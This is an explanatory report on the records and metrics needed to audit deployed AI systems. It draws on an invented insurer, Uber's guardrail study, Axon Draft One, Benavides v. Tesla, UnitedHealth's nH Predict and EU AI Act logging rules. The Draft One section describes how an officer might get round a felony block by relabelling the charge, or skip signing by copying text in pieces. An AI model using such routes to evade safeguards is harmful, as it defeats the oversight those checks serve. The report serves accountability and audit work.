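A dashboard may show the current threshold, but it rarely shows what the organisation gave up by choosing it. Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 requests a month, 9,000 of which meet the policy, and can run its system at either of two settings. All the numbers are invented.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals, out of 9,000 eligible requests | 450 (5%) | 90 (1%) |
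| Wrongful approvals, out of 1,000 ineligible requests | 50 (5%) | 200 (20%) |
| All errors | 500 | 290 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 97.1% |
| Requests approved | 8,600 | 9,110 |

Moving from A to B prevents 360 wrongful refusals a month and adds 150 wrongful approvals. Accuracy rises even though wrongful approvals quadruple, because eligible requests outnumber ineligible ones nine to one. B causes less harm overall as long as a wrongful approval is less than 2.4 times (360/150) as bad as a wrongful refusal. Many people would accept B for physiotherapy, but A might be the right choice for a drug with dangerous side effects.

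If an auditor arrives a year later and finds only the accuracy line and the current setting, they can see that monthly errors fell from 500 to 290, but not how many of the 290 were wrongful refusals and how many were wrongful approvals. They also can't tell what the old setting was, who gained from the change, or whether anyone at the insurer knew it would let more ineligible requests through. The decision may have been sensible, but the insurer doesn't have the records to show that.

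Two more totals would recover the split. Let R be the number of wrongful refusals and P the number of wrongful approvals. The accuracy line gives

R + P = 290

If the insurer also kept the number of eligible requests and the number approved, then

9,000 − R + P = 9,110, so P − R = 110

and therefore P = 200 and R = 90. In practice, the number of eligible requests would be an estimate from a checked sample, and so would the result.

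A total can't show why the choice was made. *Neutral Is Not Free* (2026), which covers product changes with no clear effect in tests, suggests that a central board should set the threshold for blocking a launch. The company then has to declare how much expected loss it will accept in return for faster development. An insurer would make the same kind of declaration if it recorded its own version of the 2.4 when it changed the setting.

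Uber found a similar trade-off when it tested a real guardrail. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether requests to Uber's AI agents, and the agents' replies, stay within each agent's job. The paper compares several ways of instructing the guardrail, using a set of labelled messages. The table shows three of these ways.

| What the guardrail received | Accuracy | Forbidden messages allowed | Legitimate messages blocked |
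|---|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent | 85.7% | 25.0% | 3.7% |
| A refined list of permitted requests and replies | 95.9% | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| Lists of both permitted and forbidden ones | 94.9% | 2.0% | 8.2% |

The most accurate version let through more than twice the share of forbidden messages that the last version did. Pal and colleagues prefer it because it blocks far fewer legitimate messages. That choice is reasonable for a ride-booking assistant, but a bank might make the opposite choice.

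The guardrail's measured accuracy also depended on how the team classified messages that combined a legitimate request with a forbidden one. The guardrail blocked 92.2 per cent of these messages. Its accuracy was 88.6 per cent when the team counted them as messages it should allow, and 95.6 per cent when the team counted them as messages it should block, although its decisions were the same. A change in the scoring rules could therefore move an accuracy line by seven points, so a reviewer needs to know which rules applied on each date.

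### Block rates, override rates and errors

Block rates are much easier to put on a dashboard than accuracy, because they need only the guardrail's own decisions, while calculating accuracy requires somebody to establish the right answer. Pal and colleagues warn that allow and block rates are not estimates of how often the guardrail is wrong. In the insurer's case, a system that refused exactly the 1,000 ineligible requests would have a refusal rate of 10 per cent and no errors. A system that refused 1,000 eligible requests and approved all the ineligible ones would have the same refusal rate but 2,000 errors.

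Uber estimates its guardrail's error rates by having a stronger model judge sampled interactions without seeing the guardrail's decision. An independent check then settles the cases where the two disagree and a sample of those where they agree, since both models can make the same mistake. Uber reports that in production the guardrail wrongly blocks fewer than 1 per cent of legitimate interactions and wrongly allows fewer than 2 per cent of those it should stop.

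Another 2.1 per cent of Uber's production prompts exceed a length limit and are rejected before they reach the guardrail model. Uber tracks these rejections separately. If an insurer included such rejections in its block rate, a reviewer might mistake them for judgments about content. The longest requests may also come from the patients with the most complicated histories.

Override rates for drug alerts can be misread in the same way. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 alerts about drug interactions in American primary care practices, of which clinicians overrode about 60 per cent. Reviewers checked 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged 68.2 per cent appropriate. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers overrode 78.2 per cent of 4,120 alerts about drugs that can harm the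 kidneys. Reviewers examined 289 of those overrides and judged only 29.4 per cent appropriate.

The two studies used different samples and criteria, so 68.2 and 29.4 per cent can't be compared precisely. But an override rate alone can't show whether the clinicians or the alerts are at fault, and sometimes it is mostly the alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reviewed 382 alerts for 20 medications whose alerts physicians often overrode, and found only 7.3 per cent of those alerts clinically relevant.

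Asking users for a reason does not necessarily help. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) studied 101,492 drug allergy alerts at an Alabama hospital in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9 per cent of them, and the most common recorded reason, at 42.8 per cent, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions". Physicians told the researchers informally that they often expected a false alarm and picked a meaningless reason, such as the default.

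In 70 per cent of the alerts, the patient had received the drug before, which suggests that many of the overrides were sensible. Masud and colleagues accept that clinicians may also override most interruptions out of habit, and the log is consistent with both explanations. If the insurer added a menu of reasons next to the "confirm" button, its managers would get a tidy chart that also couldn't distinguish sensible decisions from habit.

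### Errors that stay below the alarm

Accumulated risk is harm or exposure that is small in each decision or period but large in total. Under setting B, the insurer wrongly refuses 90 of its 10,000 monthly requests, or 0.9 per cent. An alarm set to sound when wrongful refusals reach 1 per cent of requests would never sound, yet the insurer would wrongly refuse 1,080 requests over a year.

The error rate also depends on the denominator. The same 90 wrong refusals are 1 per cent of eligible requests but about 10 per cent of the 890 refusals, so an alarm set to sound when more than 5 per cent of refusals were wrong would go off every month.

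The 90 wrongful refusals may also be concentrated in one group. Suppose 300 of the eligible requests come from patients with a rare joint disease, and 60 of those are wrongly refused. The insurer then wrongly refuses 20 per cent of these patients' requests and about 0.3 per cent of everyone else's. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of monitoring methods, describes checks on subgroups as a search for failures that aggregate results hide. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) proposes a statistical test of whether any subgroup's performance has fallen by more than a chosen tolerance. Such checks work only for groups that can be identified from the data, so the insurer would need to keep the diagnosis in a form that software can sort.

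A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is a standard way to detect small, persistent excesses. Each month it adds the amount by which errors exceed a reference level, and it never drops below zero:

C(this month) = max(0, C(last month) + errors − reference level)

If the insurer sets the reference level at 70 wrongful refusals a month and the alarm to sound when the accumulated excess is above 100, then 90 wrongful refusals a month add 20 to the excess each time. The excess reaches 100 in the fifth month, and the alarm sounds in the sixth.

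*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used CUSUM charts to track a model's sensitivity, the share of cancers it finds, in separate patient groups. The charts detected lasting drops quickly, with few false alarms. Some of the tests used simulated changes, which may be easier to spot than real ones. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) reports that drift in practice is often gradual and lists detecting subtle shifts as an open problem.

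Retries let risk accumulate within a single case. Suppose the insurer's validator misses 10 per cent of faulty drafts, and the model would produce three faulty drafts in a row if the validator kept rejecting them. The validator catches all three with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the chance that one gets through is 27.1 per cent.

This assumes that the three checks are independent, so that missing one draft doesn't change the validator's chance of missing the next. That is often doubtful. If the model repeats the same fault and the validator either always or never catches it, the chance falls to 10 per cent. However the checks are related, the chance can't exceed 30 per cent, the sum of the three separate chances.

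If the checks are independent, 1,000 such cases would produce 2,710 drafts, because the system stops as soon as one passes. The validator would reject 2,439 of them, and the dashboard would correctly show that the validator catches 90 per cent of faulty drafts. But 271 of the 1,000 cases would continue with a faulty draft, which the insurer would see only by counting cases as well as drafts.

Individual complaints may not expose such harm either. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of researchers and practitioners, collected for the American standards agency NIST. It cites earlier work on the question of how incident reports could capture harm that is spread over thousands of people and perhaps unobservable in any one case. A patient who receives 12 sessions instead of 20 may recover slowly and never suspect the insurer's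 software.

### Drift and missing answers

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs or performance. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), another review, divides the methods for detecting one form of it into two kinds. Methods based on error rates measure a fall in performance directly, but they need verified correct answers. Methods that compare the distribution of data over time don't need those answers, but they flag some changes that don't affect performance. Participants in NIST's workshops said the lack of good reference answers was an obstacle, and also asked whether anyone had set a performance baseline.

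The insurer might learn of a wrongful refusal only if the patient appeals. If 9 of the 90 patients appeal and win, the dashboard shows 9 errors. A later fall to 4 could mean that the system has improved or that a new refusal letter discourages appeals.

Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome used to check it. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) discusses this problem in medicine, where clinicians respond to a warning to prevent the predicted harm. In an invented example, a model warns about 100 patients, 70 of whom would get worse without treatment. Doctors treat them and prevent 40 of the 70 from getting worse. The outcome data then show 30 correct warnings and 70 apparent false alarms, although the model was right 70 times. Anyone who evaluates the model later needs a record of what the doctors did after each warning.

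Random checks avoid some of these difficulties. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that an AI system reports as normal without a radiologist, because users of medical devices typically report few adverse events. Each month, the insurer could ask experienced staff to decide a random 200 refusals and 200 approvals again without seeing the original outcomes. Under setting B, they would find about 20 wrongful refusals and 4 wrongful approvals, if the files still contained everything they needed.

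Few medical AI models seem to have formal monitoring plans. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites research in which only about 9 per cent of healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had plans for surveillance after deployment. The share actually monitored may be higher, because a hospital may monitor a model whose developer submitted no plan. However, *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, claims that most deployed clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated.

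### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. Suppose the insurance employee notices that a refusal is wrong and changes it to an approval. The patient gets the treatment, and the dashboard counts one more completed case. Unless the log keeps both the refusal and the approval, the insurer loses the evidence that its system wrongly refused the treatment.

Other industries record failures even when they cause no harm. According to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), the US National Institutes of Health treats any escape of an organism from containment, such as a spill, as an incident, even if nobody came close to falling ill. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that some aviation reporting systems offer limited immunity from enforcement to encourage voluntary reporting. *Keeping an Eye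 on AI* (2026) describes air services in which organisations also log and measure AI errors that cause no safety incident.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that organisations using AI should adopt the same habit, with simple reporting channels and protection for those who raise concerns. It bases this argument on research into high-reliability industries and offers no data on AI deployments. The insurer could easily try the proposal, since software could list every case in which an employee reversed the system's draft.

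A count of reversed refusals would still need interpretation. If employees reversed 40 refusals in March and 2 in June, the model might have improved, or the employees might have stopped checking. Reviewing a sample of June's refusals would help distinguish between these explanations.

### How people read the figures

There is little direct evidence on how well people interpret dashboards for deployed AI systems, but studies of related tasks give some reason for caution. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020), 150 online workers guessed which wrong label an image classifier had given a picture. Showing visual explanations of the model's output lowered average accuracy by roughly 10 per cent. *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* (2020) tested how machine learning experts audit a predictive model, but it used a questionnaire with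 fixed views instead of a dashboard they could explore.

Neither study shows whether a manager who sees accuracy rising would notice that wrongful approvals had quadrupled. An experiment could test this by giving managers the insurer's figures with and without the two kinds of error shown separately.

Participants in the NIST workshops also raised Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. If the insurer paid bonuses for completed cases, employees would have a reason to click "confirm" quickly, and the chart would look better. The participants' point is expert opinion, but it is a good reason to ask, before relying on a figure, whose performance the figure was used to judge.

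### From a figure back to its cases

A summary figure is much more useful to a reviewer who can open the cases behind it. To do that, the reviewer needs the case identifiers, the dates covered, the definition used for counting, and the versions and thresholds in force, and the underlying files must exist.

*Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* describes a deployed model that suppressed some of the alerts prompting clinicians about shingles vaccination. Its dashboard tracked the daily volume of alerts and the percentage suppressed. If the volume was unusual, staff could examine the alert log and the related patient records to find the cause.

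Events recorded in a database can be missing from the case files. In *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*, Schneider, Punjani and colleagues (2026) searched patients' charts for 65 alerts from a Canadian hospital's database. They confirmed 57, with the clinician's name, the time to the minute and the override all matching. Some of the others were absent from the charts. The sample is small, but it suggests that a reviewer who read only the charts could miss alerts that the hospital's totals include. NIST's participants reported a related difficulty with logs scattered across several systems.

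For every interaction, Uber's guardrail telemetry includes the decision, the agent, the policy version and the final outcome. Uber also stores the policies as versioned records, so a reviewer could find out which rules applied to a blocked request. But the reviewer might well be unable to read the request itself. The routine metrics leave out the prompts, the responses and the lists of permitted and forbidden requests. Uber keeps only a sample of the content, in reduced or redacted form and with restricted access, and deletes it after a set period.

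Privacy is a sound reason for these limits, but case identifiers are much less sensitive than prompts, and the insurer could keep them for longer under restricted access. If an audit later traced the 1,080 wrongful refusals to setting B, the insurer would need those identifiers to find the patients it owed treatment and reopen their claims, because a monthly count of 90 doesn't identify them.

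## Case reports in which the record decided the review

EFF, a digital rights group, asked American police departments for the reports they had produced with Draft One, Axon software that drafts police reports from body-camera audio. The Lafayette Police Department in Indiana replied that it could not create a list of them. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000, all from December 2024 to March 2025. Its staff could search for the words "Draft One" because the office puts a statement about the use of AI at the bottom of each of these reports. Lafayette did not require such a statement.

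### The missing first draft of a police report

Prosecutors and courts rely on police reports when they decide criminal cases. To write a report with Draft One, an officer selects a recording, enters the type of incident and the severity of any charge, and receives a draft based on its transcript. The officer edits the draft and types their name under a statement that they have reviewed it. They then submit the report in Axon's records system or copy the text into their department's own system.

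When EFF published its investigation in July 2025, Draft One saved neither the original draft nor the edited versions. Once an officer had copied the text and closed the browser window, only the final report remained. EFF gives the example of a report that says someone "made a threatening gesture". Those words are an eyewitness's account if the officer added them, but a guess if the software wrote them, because it processes only the sound. Nobody could tell from the final report who had written them, and the officer might not remember.

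EFF campaigns against AI-written police reports, so its conclusions call for some caution. But Axon's product manager for generative AI confirmed at a roundtable that the company did not store the original draft. He said this was "by design", because Axon did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and for attorneys' offices. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), unfinished text stays only in the browser to prevent reports from being stored outside the department's own records system.

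The concern about copies is reasonable, since police reports contain sensitive information and a department may not want duplicates on a supplier's servers. The point about disclosure is a much weaker defence of the design, because a defendant's lawyer relies on disclosure to get the material needed to challenge a report, and that may include material the other side finds inconvenient to disclose.

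Another Axon employee argued that an officer using a word processor would not have to save every version either. EFF replies that a word processor holds one person's writing, while a Draft One report combines the work of two parties. EFF's argument is stronger. A reviewer needs only a copy of the text as the software gave it to the officer, not every version.

### What Draft One's logs contain

Axon's Draft One, which drafts police reports, logs each request with the officer's name, the recordings used, the type of incident, the level of the charge, and whether the officer had made an arrest. By default, the software blocks drafts for felonies or arrests, though a department can change this. If an officer's request is blocked because the charge is a felony, and the officer changes it to a misdemeanour and tries again, both requests stay in the log. According to Axon's guide, one purpose of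 the log entry is to record such changes.

The insurer's validator in the physiotherapy case left no such evidence of its retry. But a supervisor would still have to compare the two entries with the facts of the incident to tell whether the officer had corrected a mistake or got around the restriction.

The log also stores the full statement that the officer signed. In the default wording, the officer confirms that they reviewed the report in detail and are willing to testify to its accuracy. This is a stronger commitment than clicking "confirm", but a typed name does not prove careful reading. In Axon's browser version, an officer can copy up to half of a draft, 250 characters at a time, before having to sign. In that case the log would contain a request but no signature, even though the report contained the software's text.

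Departments can switch on two further checks. One inserts absurd sentences into the draft, such as a claim that an international spy network consisted of trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer deletes them. Deleting them is some evidence that the officer looked through the text. The other check requires the officer to change between 10 and 40 per cent of the words. This is weaker evidence, because moving words around counts as a change, so an officer could meet the requirement without correcting anything.

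Axon sometimes held information that its customers lacked. In August 2024 a Politico journalist asked the police department in Frederick, Colorado, for its Draft One reports. An Axon representative first said the department would have to go through each officer's log, because the software had no filter for such reports. Axon then sent the department a list, explaining that it tracked the use of Draft One internally. A few days later it sent code that the department could use to extract the data.

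Anyone who asked only the police department would have concluded that no list existed. By May 2026, Axon's guide described a report that shows a department all its officers' use of Draft One.

### California's law and Axon's response

California responded with a law, SB 524. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 October 2025, and it requires a written disclosure on every page of a report produced with AI, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. According to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, an officer must sign to verify the report's accuracy, and the agency must keep the first AI-created draft for as long as it keeps the official report. The agency must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI.

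The California Public Defenders Association sponsored the bill. The association's director, Kate Chatfield, said in a California State Senate press release that police narratives too often become the "default truth" even when they contain errors.

An earlier version of the bill (California Legislature, 2025) would have required the software to keep every change to the draft and identify each person who made one. The final law covers only the "first draft", which an analysis for the California Legislature defines as the initial document or narrative produced solely by AI.

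For most purposes the first draft is enough. A reviewer can compare it with the signed report and see what people added, removed or kept. If the threatening gesture is in the report but not in the draft, a person added it. The comparison would not show when, or whether the officer made the change alone or at a supervisor's request. The earlier version would at least have identified who typed the words.

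EFF had pointed out in July that Draft One could not comply with the bill because it did not keep first drafts. In its guide, Axon announces a feature for December 2025 that keeps them, and says it supports new legislation. The speed of the change suggests that Axon had chosen not to keep first drafts, rather than being technically unable to. The feature is available only to US law enforcement and is off by default. Axon says the default setting avoids storing drafts before a department has updated its policies.

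Even with the feature on, the record omits any extra details that the officer typed or dictated for the software to include before it wrote the draft. Axon does not store these details, and the log shows only whether the officer provided any. Suppose a saved draft includes the claim that a driver smelled of alcohol, but nobody mentions this on the recording. If the log shows that the officer added details, the claim may have come from the officer, or the software may have added it without any basis. A reviewer can't tell who is responsible for the claim, even with the draft that SB 524 was meant to preserve.

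A saved draft can also disappear too early. One setting deletes drafts when the department deletes the related recordings. If a department kept recordings for two years and reports for ten, it would lose the drafts eight years before the reports. Axon warns departments not to use this setting if they must keep reports longer than recordings, which matters in California because of the law's retention rule. A department also loses drafts when it seals part of an incident and redacts the narrative, unless someone downloads them first.

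EFF reports that the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, avoided the problem by deciding not to accept any police narrative written with the help of AI.

### Crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

Before Axon changed its Draft One software, it did not keep a draft after the officer closed the window. In a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida, the record still existed, although the manufacturer had said it was unavailable.

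The crash happened in Key Largo on 25 April 2019. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a jury put Tesla's share of the responsibility for the crash at 33 per cent, according to Claims Journal (2026), and Tesla was ordered to pay $243 million. By then the plaintiffs had the crash data that Tesla had said was unavailable.

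Data from a car can help a jury separate what the driver did from what the software did in the last seconds before a crash, which is valuable when the driver admits he was looking for his phone. The data does not depend on the driver's memory, but it does depend on what the manufacturer chose to have the car record.

It is unclear how much the recovered data influenced the verdict. Judge Beth Bloom later said that the evidence at trial "more than supports" it, but she was referring to the evidence as a whole. The dispute may also have affected the jury's view of Tesla. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* reports that trust in the company came up several times in the case, including in closing arguments. If a company says it has no data and turns out to be wrong, a jury has a reason to doubt its other statements, even if the mistake was honest.

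Zhao's lost grant log showed why a reviewer should not treat a missing record as proof of a violation. The Tesla case shows why a reviewer should also ask for evidence before accepting that a record is missing. It helps to ask where the data would have been stored, who searched for it and whether a copy was sent elsewhere.

Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in a decision made public in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending, with its latest update dated 9 July 2026. The Chamber and its allies have asked the appeal court to set the verdict aside, arguing that it creates a duty to adopt non-standard safety features and that the punitive damages are excessive. The court could accept either argument without ruling on the crash data, so a reversal would not necessarily change what the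 case shows about records.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The closest real counterpart to the physiotherapy case is a lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group, an American health insurer. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages care for patients who have left hospital but still need treatment, often in a skilled nursing facility. naviHealth uses a prediction program called nH Predict to help manage this care.

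One of the patients, Gene Lokken, went into hospital in May 2022. His medical records mention a fractured leg and ankle, and he received physical therapy in early July. UnitedHealth's plan then stopped covering his care, and appeals on his behalf failed. He has since died. His estate and other patients or their families are suing UnitedHealth, alleging that it used nH Predict to refuse care in breach of its insurance agreements.

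In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, so the main question is whether they did. That question is much narrower than whether the refusals were medically right, and the answer depends largely on records of who did what.

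UnitedHealth Group says in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that nH Predict does not refuse care. According to this filing, the program estimates how long a patient will stay in the facility, how much they are likely to improve, and what help they will need afterwards. Care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists or other licensed professionals, use the estimates for planning. They may approve further care but not refuse it, and must refer doubtful cases to a medical director, who is a physician. UnitedHealth says these directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

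According to the filing, coordinators also use nH Predict less directly, to help set the date of the next review, when they either approve a longer stay or refer the case to a director. UnitedHealth says the coordinator remains responsible for the schedule and uses clinical judgment.

Suppose the program predicts a stay of 17 days, so the coordinator schedules a review for day 15. The director, who has never seen the prediction, ends coverage from day 18. Without the prediction, the coordinator might have scheduled the review for day 22, and the patient might have had another week of care. Even if UnitedHealth's account of who refuses care is accurate, the program would still have influenced when the refusal came.

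To check for this, a reviewer would need each patient's prediction, the review dates and the reasons for them, and whatever the director had on screen. UnitedHealth has agreed to produce templates of nH Predict's reports, data on the number of notices ending coverage, and a sample of patients' administrative records. The templates show what a report could contain, but not what nH Predict predicted for Lokken or whether anyone opened that report.

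### What the court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose

UnitedHealth wanted the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota to address first whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases, but the court refused to split the case this way. The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) settled a long list of disputes about evidence. The table gives the main results.

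| Subject | UnitedHealth must disclose | UnitedHealth need not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and training | Documents on skilled nursing claims since January 2017 | Documents on types of facility where it did not use nH Predict |
| The program | How it works, its goals and expected benefits, whether its purpose was to replace physicians' decisions, and who developed it | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
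| Money | Projected savings on post-acute claims, and documents on buying naviHealth to handle them | Its overall value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Government investigations of its use of AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations concerning other algorithms or AI tools |
| Staff | Evaluation, pay and discipline documents since November 2017 for those who make post-acute care recommendations | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
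| Oversight | Its AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and the members' names | |
| Individual decisions | The directors and coordinators involved in ending coverage for 300 patients | The same names for every patient in the proposed class |

The patients' lawyers will not see the source code, but this may matter less than it seems, because the code could show how nH Predict calculates a length of stay, while the contract claims depend on whether people or the program made the decisions. The code and data would matter much more if the patients had to prove that the predictions were inaccurate or biased. The order comes close to the whole-process review that Cobbe and colleagues recommend.

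The order also covers documents from before July 2019, when UnitedHealth began using nH Predict. UnitedHealth objected to producing them, but the court disagreed because the patients are entitled to find out whether policies, training and staff incentives changed when the company adopted the program. A reviewer can make that comparison only if the organisation kept records from before it introduced the AI system, a period that AI logs don't cover.

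The court cites a US Senate report from October 2024, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it does not isolate the effect of nH Predict, because UnitedHealth handed the work to naviHealth in the same month. New staff, procedures or targets could also explain the rise. The documents on incentives may help separate these explanations. For example, if coordinators received better evaluations for keeping stays close to the predicted length, nH Predict could have influenced decisions even though only physicians signed the refusals.

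The limit of 300 patients is a compromise. UnitedHealth said that identifying everyone involved in ending coverage would cover thousands of current and former employees. A sample of 300 can still reveal a fairly rare practice. Suppose that nH Predict had replaced a physician's judgment in 1 per cent of cases. If the 300 were chosen at random, the probability that they included at least one such case would be

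1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The order does not specify how to choose the patients, and a sample picked by either side would not support this calculation. Even with the names, someone would have to question these employees about decisions several years old, or find a file that shows what they relied on.

By February 2026, UnitedHealth had applied 22 sets of search terms to the files of 16 people and other sources, collected more than 50,000 documents for review, and handed over about 5,500 of them, or nearly 55,000 pages. The court still found that several of its answers were inadequate. The size of the archive doesn't show whether it contains what a director saw on the day of a refusal.

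No court has yet decided whether nH Predict replaced physicians. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies the allegations and notes that the court has not certified the case as a class action. The company says it lacks the knowledge to confirm many details of the patients' treatment and that the medical records are the best evidence of their own contents.

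### Years between a decision and its review

In these lawsuits, the people affected knew about the harm almost at once, but working out what part the software had played took years. The Tesla verdict came more than six years after the crash. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota expects the parties in the UnitedHealth case to be ready for trial in about December 2027, more than five years after Lokken's therapy. The proposed class covers refusals from as early as November 2019, which will be eight years old by then.

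The evidence gets worse over such periods even if nobody deletes anything. The court ordered UnitedHealth to give the "last-known addresses" of the staff involved, acknowledging that some may be hard to find. Even if a former coordinator is found, they probably won't remember why one patient's review fell on a particular day in 2022.

Short retention periods make this worse. About 16 months passed between Lokken's therapy in July 2022 and the start of the lawsuit in November 2023. If the insurer in the physiotherapy case deleted its rejected drafts after a year and a patient sued after 16 months, the approving draft would already be gone, and an order to preserve evidence would come too late to save it.

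A person may also never learn that software was involved. SB 524 requires agencies to keep the AI-written draft of a police report and to disclose that they used AI. Without the disclosure, a defendant reading what looks like an ordinary report would have no reason to ask for the draft, so keeping it would do little.

### What case reports can show

Each of these cases became public because someone knew or suspected that something had gone wrong and had the means to pursue the records. The cases therefore do not show how often AI systems leave too little evidence behind. Neither EFF's investigation nor a single crash can establish what share of police departments would fail to list their AI-written reports or what share of manufacturers overlook their own data.

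Published disputes probably come mostly from cases where enough evidence survived to start an argument but not to resolve it. An organisation with a complete record may settle a complaint quickly, so the case never reaches the news. Other records may be so thin that the person affected never suspects the software or can't find a lawyer willing to take the case.

Case reports are much better evidence of how records fail, because one confirmed example is enough to show that something can happen. Frederick's police department, for example, could not list its own AI-written reports, although its supplier could. The UnitedHealth litigation cannot yet show what part nH Predict played in refusals, because the parties still dispute the basic facts. It does show which documents a court considered relevant to that question, and many of them, such as staff evaluations and projected savings, would never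 appear in a software log.

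## What the law requires to be recorded, and what checks of compliance found

A court can only order a company to hand over documents it still has, but legislators can require organisations to create records before any dispute begins. The European Union's AI Act does this for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. It gives separate duties to the provider, which develops a system or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

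High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, and some AI in the products they cover is also high-risk.

The insurer in the physiotherapy case may fall outside both groups. For health insurance, Annex III covers only risk assessment and pricing, and a refusal to pay for treatment is arguably neither. A public health service that used the same software to decide who gets treatment would very probably be covered. The insurer's system is still useful for testing what information the duties would preserve.

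### Logging duties in the AI Act

The table summarises the main duties. It is based on *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with this year's changes marked.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
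| 13 | Provider | Where relevant, explain how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs | |
| 18 | Provider | Keep the technical documentation available to authorities | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control | A period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control | The same |

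Other EU or national laws, especially data protection law, can change the six-month minimum.

Six months is short compared with the time disputes take. In the nH Predict case, a log of Gene Lokken's care kept for six months would have disappeared about ten months before the lawsuit began. A regulator could argue that an "appropriate" period is longer when people can contest a decision for years, but neither article gives an example.

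The Act also has very different rules for documents about a system and records of what it did. Four years after a refusal, a reviewer might be able to read how the provider designed and tested the system but find no log of the run that produced the refusal.

National authorities can obtain a provider's logs by making a reasoned request. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documentation. Since July 2026 they have had to ask the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. That authority can then request the documentation from the provider or deployer. None of these provisions gives the patient access to the logs.

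### When the duties begin

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the logging duties but left the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) unchanged. The law firm Cooley (2026) reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after its publication. According to the official text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I products. The original date for Annex III was 2 August 2026.

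The European Commission may narrow these duties for some products. By 2 August 2027, it must specify where existing product laws offer equivalent protection, and in those cases it can limit several of the Act's requirements, including those on logging.

Operators of systems already on the market or in service when the high-risk rules begin to apply have to comply only if the system's design later changes significantly. Suppose two employers use the same recruitment software, but one provider put its copy into service in November 2027, before the rules apply, and another did so in January 2028. The second copy needs logging from the start, while the first may never need it. The Act doesn't specify whether rewriting a system prompt counts as a significant change, although a new prompt can alter outcomes as much as a new model.

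Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed.

### Prompts, rejected drafts and filters

Article 12 does not list the events that most high-risk systems must log. As Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* sets out, the logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
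- helping the provider monitor the system after its release
- helping the deployer monitor how the system operates.

All three purposes concern the safety and performance of the system as a whole. They do not include reviewing individual decisions, although logs kept for these purposes may help with that.

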